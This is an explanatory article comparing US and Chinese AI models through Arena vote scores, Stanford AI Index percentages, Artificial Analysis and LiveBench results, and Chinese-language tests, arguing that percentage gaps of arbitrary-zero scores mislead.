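In October 2024, Kai-Fu Lee used the overall leaderboard to argue that 01.AI was five months behind OpenAI. At the launch of Yi-Lightning, he said the model had just passed the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released in May. As quoted by TMTPost, Lee compared only the two companies, but the headline extended his claim to the top models of both countries.

A gap in time is easier to grasp than a gap in points, but measuring it requires two closely matched models. Yi-Lightning and GPT-4o were practically tied, and Lee's figure of five months was GPT-4o's age. OpenAI had since released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September, and nobody could yet tell how long 01.AI would take to match it. 01.AI had trained on 2,000 chips while rivals were using 100,000. Lee thought that staying about six months behind would be a good result, and did not predict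 that the gap would shrink further.

The most widely quoted percentages come from the AI Index, a yearly report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* put the best US model's lead over the best Chinese one at 9.26% in January 2024 and 1.70% in February 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* put it at 2.7% in March 2026 and declared the gap "effectively closed". Both editions used the overall leaderboard. The table converts their figures into expected wins. The January 2024 gap in points comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart based on the 2025 edition.

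| Month | Best US model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Stanford's percentage | Expected US wins per 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | – | – | 103 | 9.26% | 64 |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | 1,385 | 1,362 | 23 | 1.70% | 53 |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | 1,405 | 1,400 | 5 | 0.4% | 51 |
| March 2026 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 | 2.7% | 56 |

The two editions give different figures for February 2025. The later edition used scores with style control on, which was not yet the standard setting that month, and this probably explains most of the difference. Using style control also changed the top US model from a Google model to OpenAI's o1.

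The votes do show that Chinese developers caught up a great deal between 2023 and early 2025. In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese-made model had fewer than 1,000, according to the Stanford report as cited by Fortune (2026). With a 300-point lead, GPT-4 should have won about 85 of 100 battles. But after February 2025 the gap grew from 5 points to 39 in the 2026 edition's own figures, so "effectively closed" describes early 2025 better than March 2026.

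Many others repeated Stanford's numbers. Bond, an investment firm, reprinted the 2025 chart in a report for investors as evidence that China was catching up. Stanford HAI also included the chart in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a version for policymakers. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai repeated the 2.7% figure. All these figures come from the overall leaderboard.

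Claims based on the Chinese category are rare. 01.AI and Tencent mentioned their models' Chinese ranks in technical reports, and a 2024 blog post covered Yi-Large's tie with GPT-4o. No government official or well-known analyst is known to have used the category to measure the gap. Doing so could have led to a very different conclusion, since a writer could have cited Hunyuan-TurboS's first place in May 2025 to report that China was ahead.

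### Why do percentages of Arena scores mislead?

The zero point of Arena scores is arbitrary, so percentages calculated from them are arbitrary too. Similarly, a 20°C day is not twice as hot as a 10°C day, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68° and 50°.

凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings on the Chinese news site Phoenix, gives the overall scores as of 23 November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the best Chinese-made model, was 22nd with 1,488. Here is the same lead with three different zero points:

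| Zero point | Gemini 4 Carbon | Kimi K3 | Lead in points | Lead in per cent | Expected wins for Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 | 2.6% | 56% |
| Mixtral 8x7B at 0 instead of 1,114 | 413 | 374 | 39 | 10.4% | 56% |
| 10,000 points added to every score | 11,527 | 11,488 | 39 | 0.3% | 56% |

Arena could switch to either of the other two scales tomorrow without changing a single prediction.

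The 56% counts a tie as half a win. If 36% of the battles ended in "tie" or "both are bad", as in the sample that Zheng and colleagues examined, Gemini would win about 38% of them outright and Kimi about 26%. The margin of error was ±10 points for Gemini's score and ±4 for Kimi's, or about ±11 for the gap between them. That puts Gemini's expected share of wins between 54% and 57%, a small lead but too large to be explained by chance variation in the votes.

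Ranks, by contrast, exaggerate the gap. Kimi K3 was 22nd, but all 21 models above it were within 39 points of its score, and those in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

The percentage gap also shrinks as scores rise, even if the gap in points stays the same. The US lead was 39 points in both March and November 2026, because the leading US and Chinese scores both rose by 24 points in between. As a percentage, the lead fell from 2.7% to 2.6%, which could be misread as progress by China.

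Comparing an Arena percentage with a gap on ordinary tests causes worse confusion. The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7%, from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks. The 2.7% is a difference in Arena scores, but the earlier figures are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly. On four such tests, Stanford HAI had found gaps of 13.5 to 31.6 percentage points at the end of 2023 and 0.3 to 8.1 points a year later. The 2.7% should be compared with the Arena gap of 9.26% in January 2024. Even Scientific American reported Arena gaps as percentages, writing that the top model on the leaderboard had scored about 12% higher than the tenth in early 2024 and 5% higher a year later.

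### What have other measures found?

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general questions each make up a quarter of the score. Moonshot's newest model scored 55 on the previous version of the index and ranked fourth of 215, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On version 5, which came out on 27 October 2026, it scored 46, and its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

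Kimi was the same model as before, but Artificial Analysis had dropped three tests from its index, added two and revised three others, and 60% of the index now came from tests with private questions or answers. Kimi was furthest behind on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult reasoning and knowledge questions, and on Terminal-Bench-Science, which consists of 70 research tasks. It scored 37% on the first and 34% on the second, while the best models scored 68% and 63%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the move to private ones may also have lowered Kimi's score.

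By early December the gap was 18 points. The AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported 65 points for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, by then 12th, in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, a commentary on why US models had pulled ahead again. Kimi's score had barely moved, so this time the gap grew because of new American models. 祁 considers the new tests fairer than the old ones because finishing long coding and research jobs now matters more than answering questions.

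Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, found a much smaller gap. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that the gap had averaged 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months and had fallen to 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026) explains that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench, compared with 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. LiveBench is a test whose makers regularly replace the questions so models are less likely to have seen them in training.

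A percentage makes more sense for LiveBench scores than for Arena scores, because a LiveBench score of zero means that a model earned no points. But the percentage gap is small partly because both models scored close to the maximum of 100. DeepSeek missed 18.9 points and Anthropic's model missed 16.6, so DeepSeek missed about 14% more. The comparison also covers only the best model from each country, and just three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the figure, warned that such rankings keep changing.

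Three weeks later, an updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader. Part of that gap may come from how the tests award points, which can turn small differences in accuracy into large differences in score. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a model gets credit for a task only if its work passes every check. If a task has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete about 67% of such tasks, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete about 36%.

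China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives two figures for the gap, Bloomberg's 3% and Stanford's 2.7%. They are close by coincidence. They compare different models, and Bloomberg's is a share of a LiveBench score from autumn, while Stanford's is a share of an Arena score from March.

Estimates in months differ just as much. In the same article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind since. Lee had claimed a gap of five months even before that breakthrough. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) wrote that the US lead seemed to have shrunk to weeks in July 2026. 祁 cites a long-run average of seven months from the research group Epoch AI. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which tracks models over time, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached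 the level of an earlier US model after 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

#### Tests in Chinese

None of these measures is specific to Chinese. In *Evaluating the Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese-language Contexts*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at the University of Hong Kong tested 36 American and Chinese models in Chinese without relying on public votes. The questions covered logic, common sense, school subjects, ethics and decisions under uncertainty. About 90% were new or heavily adapted, and the rest came from China's university entrance exam and existing tests. A team of 38 postgraduate researchers evaluated the answers for accuracy, logical coherence and conciseness.

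ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro (Thinking) came first with 93 points, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 (Auto) with 91.5. Auto mode automatically sets how much GPT-5 reasons, and the model lost points on some harder questions because it reasoned too little.

The results were very different on Chinese-language problems from academic Olympiads. *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, reports a score of 48 for GPT-5 in its thinking mode and 44 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. American models took the first six places. The best Chinese-made models, from Alibaba and StepFun, scored 28, and Doubao was not in the top ten. The gap was smaller on questions that included images. GPT-5 scored 91 and Doubao scored 85 in another paper by Jiang, Lu and colleagues, *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*.

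All three tests were in Chinese, and the Chinese-made models fell furthest behind on the hardest one. These models are from 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern matches the Artificial Analysis results of late 2026.

### Everyday use and the hardest tasks

A company that wants a chatbot for Chinese-speaking customers has good reason to care more about votes on Chinese prompts than about performance on physics problems. FlagEval-Arena's prompts suggest that most people use chatbots for ordinary requests. If Chinese speakers like a Chinese-made model's answers at least as much as GPT-4o's, that model is a serious competitor in their market even if it fails at research physics.

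Other evidence supports this. *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models*, an earlier University of Hong Kong comparison by Jiang, Li and Miao, found that Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 was best in Chinese and GPT-4 Turbo was best in English. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, told China Daily that Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks.

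Votes may understate how competitive Chinese models are, because voters do not pay for the answers. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash costs $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, according to 凤凰网's November rankings, while Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. In early October, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and had handled about 85 trillion tokens in 30 days.

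This argument is weaker for the present than for 2024 and 2025 because it lacks newer Chinese-language rankings. It also assumes that the people who vote in Chinese resemble the customers a company wants to reach.

Governments and AI developers often care more about whether a model can do difficult work unaided than about how it does in chat votes. 祁 argues that this ability could help a leader stay ahead, because a company can use a strong coding model to build the next one. Chat votes are a poor guide to this ability. On 23 November, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, the leader in March, both scored 1,503 on the overall leaderboard, but two weeks later Fable 5.2 was first on the Artificial Analysis index.

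The following table compares Fable 5.2 with Kimi K3.1 Pro on four measures. The first three are from Arena's November rankings, and the last is the December index.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Expected wins for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, overall | 1,503 | 1,482 | 53% |
| Arena, front-end development | 1,824 | 1,683 | 69% |
| Arena, agent tasks | 27.44% | 3.92% | – |
| Artificial Analysis index | 65 | 47 | – |

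Scores from different Arena rankings are not comparable, and the agent ranking uses a percentage called net improvement instead of an Arena score. Expected wins can be compared, though the two Claude entries used slightly different effort settings. Claude had a small lead in general chat and a large one in front-end development, which means building web pages and other interfaces. Both rankings come from blind votes, so voting itself can't explain the difference, and the kind of task matters at least as much as the voting.

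Hunyuan-TurboS shows the same thing in Chinese. Chatbot Arena's Chinese-language voters ranked it first in May 2025, but it came only 17th of 36 in the first Hong Kong test, behind GPT-4o and o4-mini. Some of the models above it came out after May, but GPT-4o and o4-mini were already out by then.

China's disadvantage on hard tasks varies, however. Yu named demanding reasoning and tool use as weaknesses of Chinese models, but in October Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding and other work on a computer's command line. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max entered Arena's front-end ranking in ninth place in November, 73 points behind Fable 5.2. With that gap, Fable 5.2 should win about 60 of 100 battles between the two.
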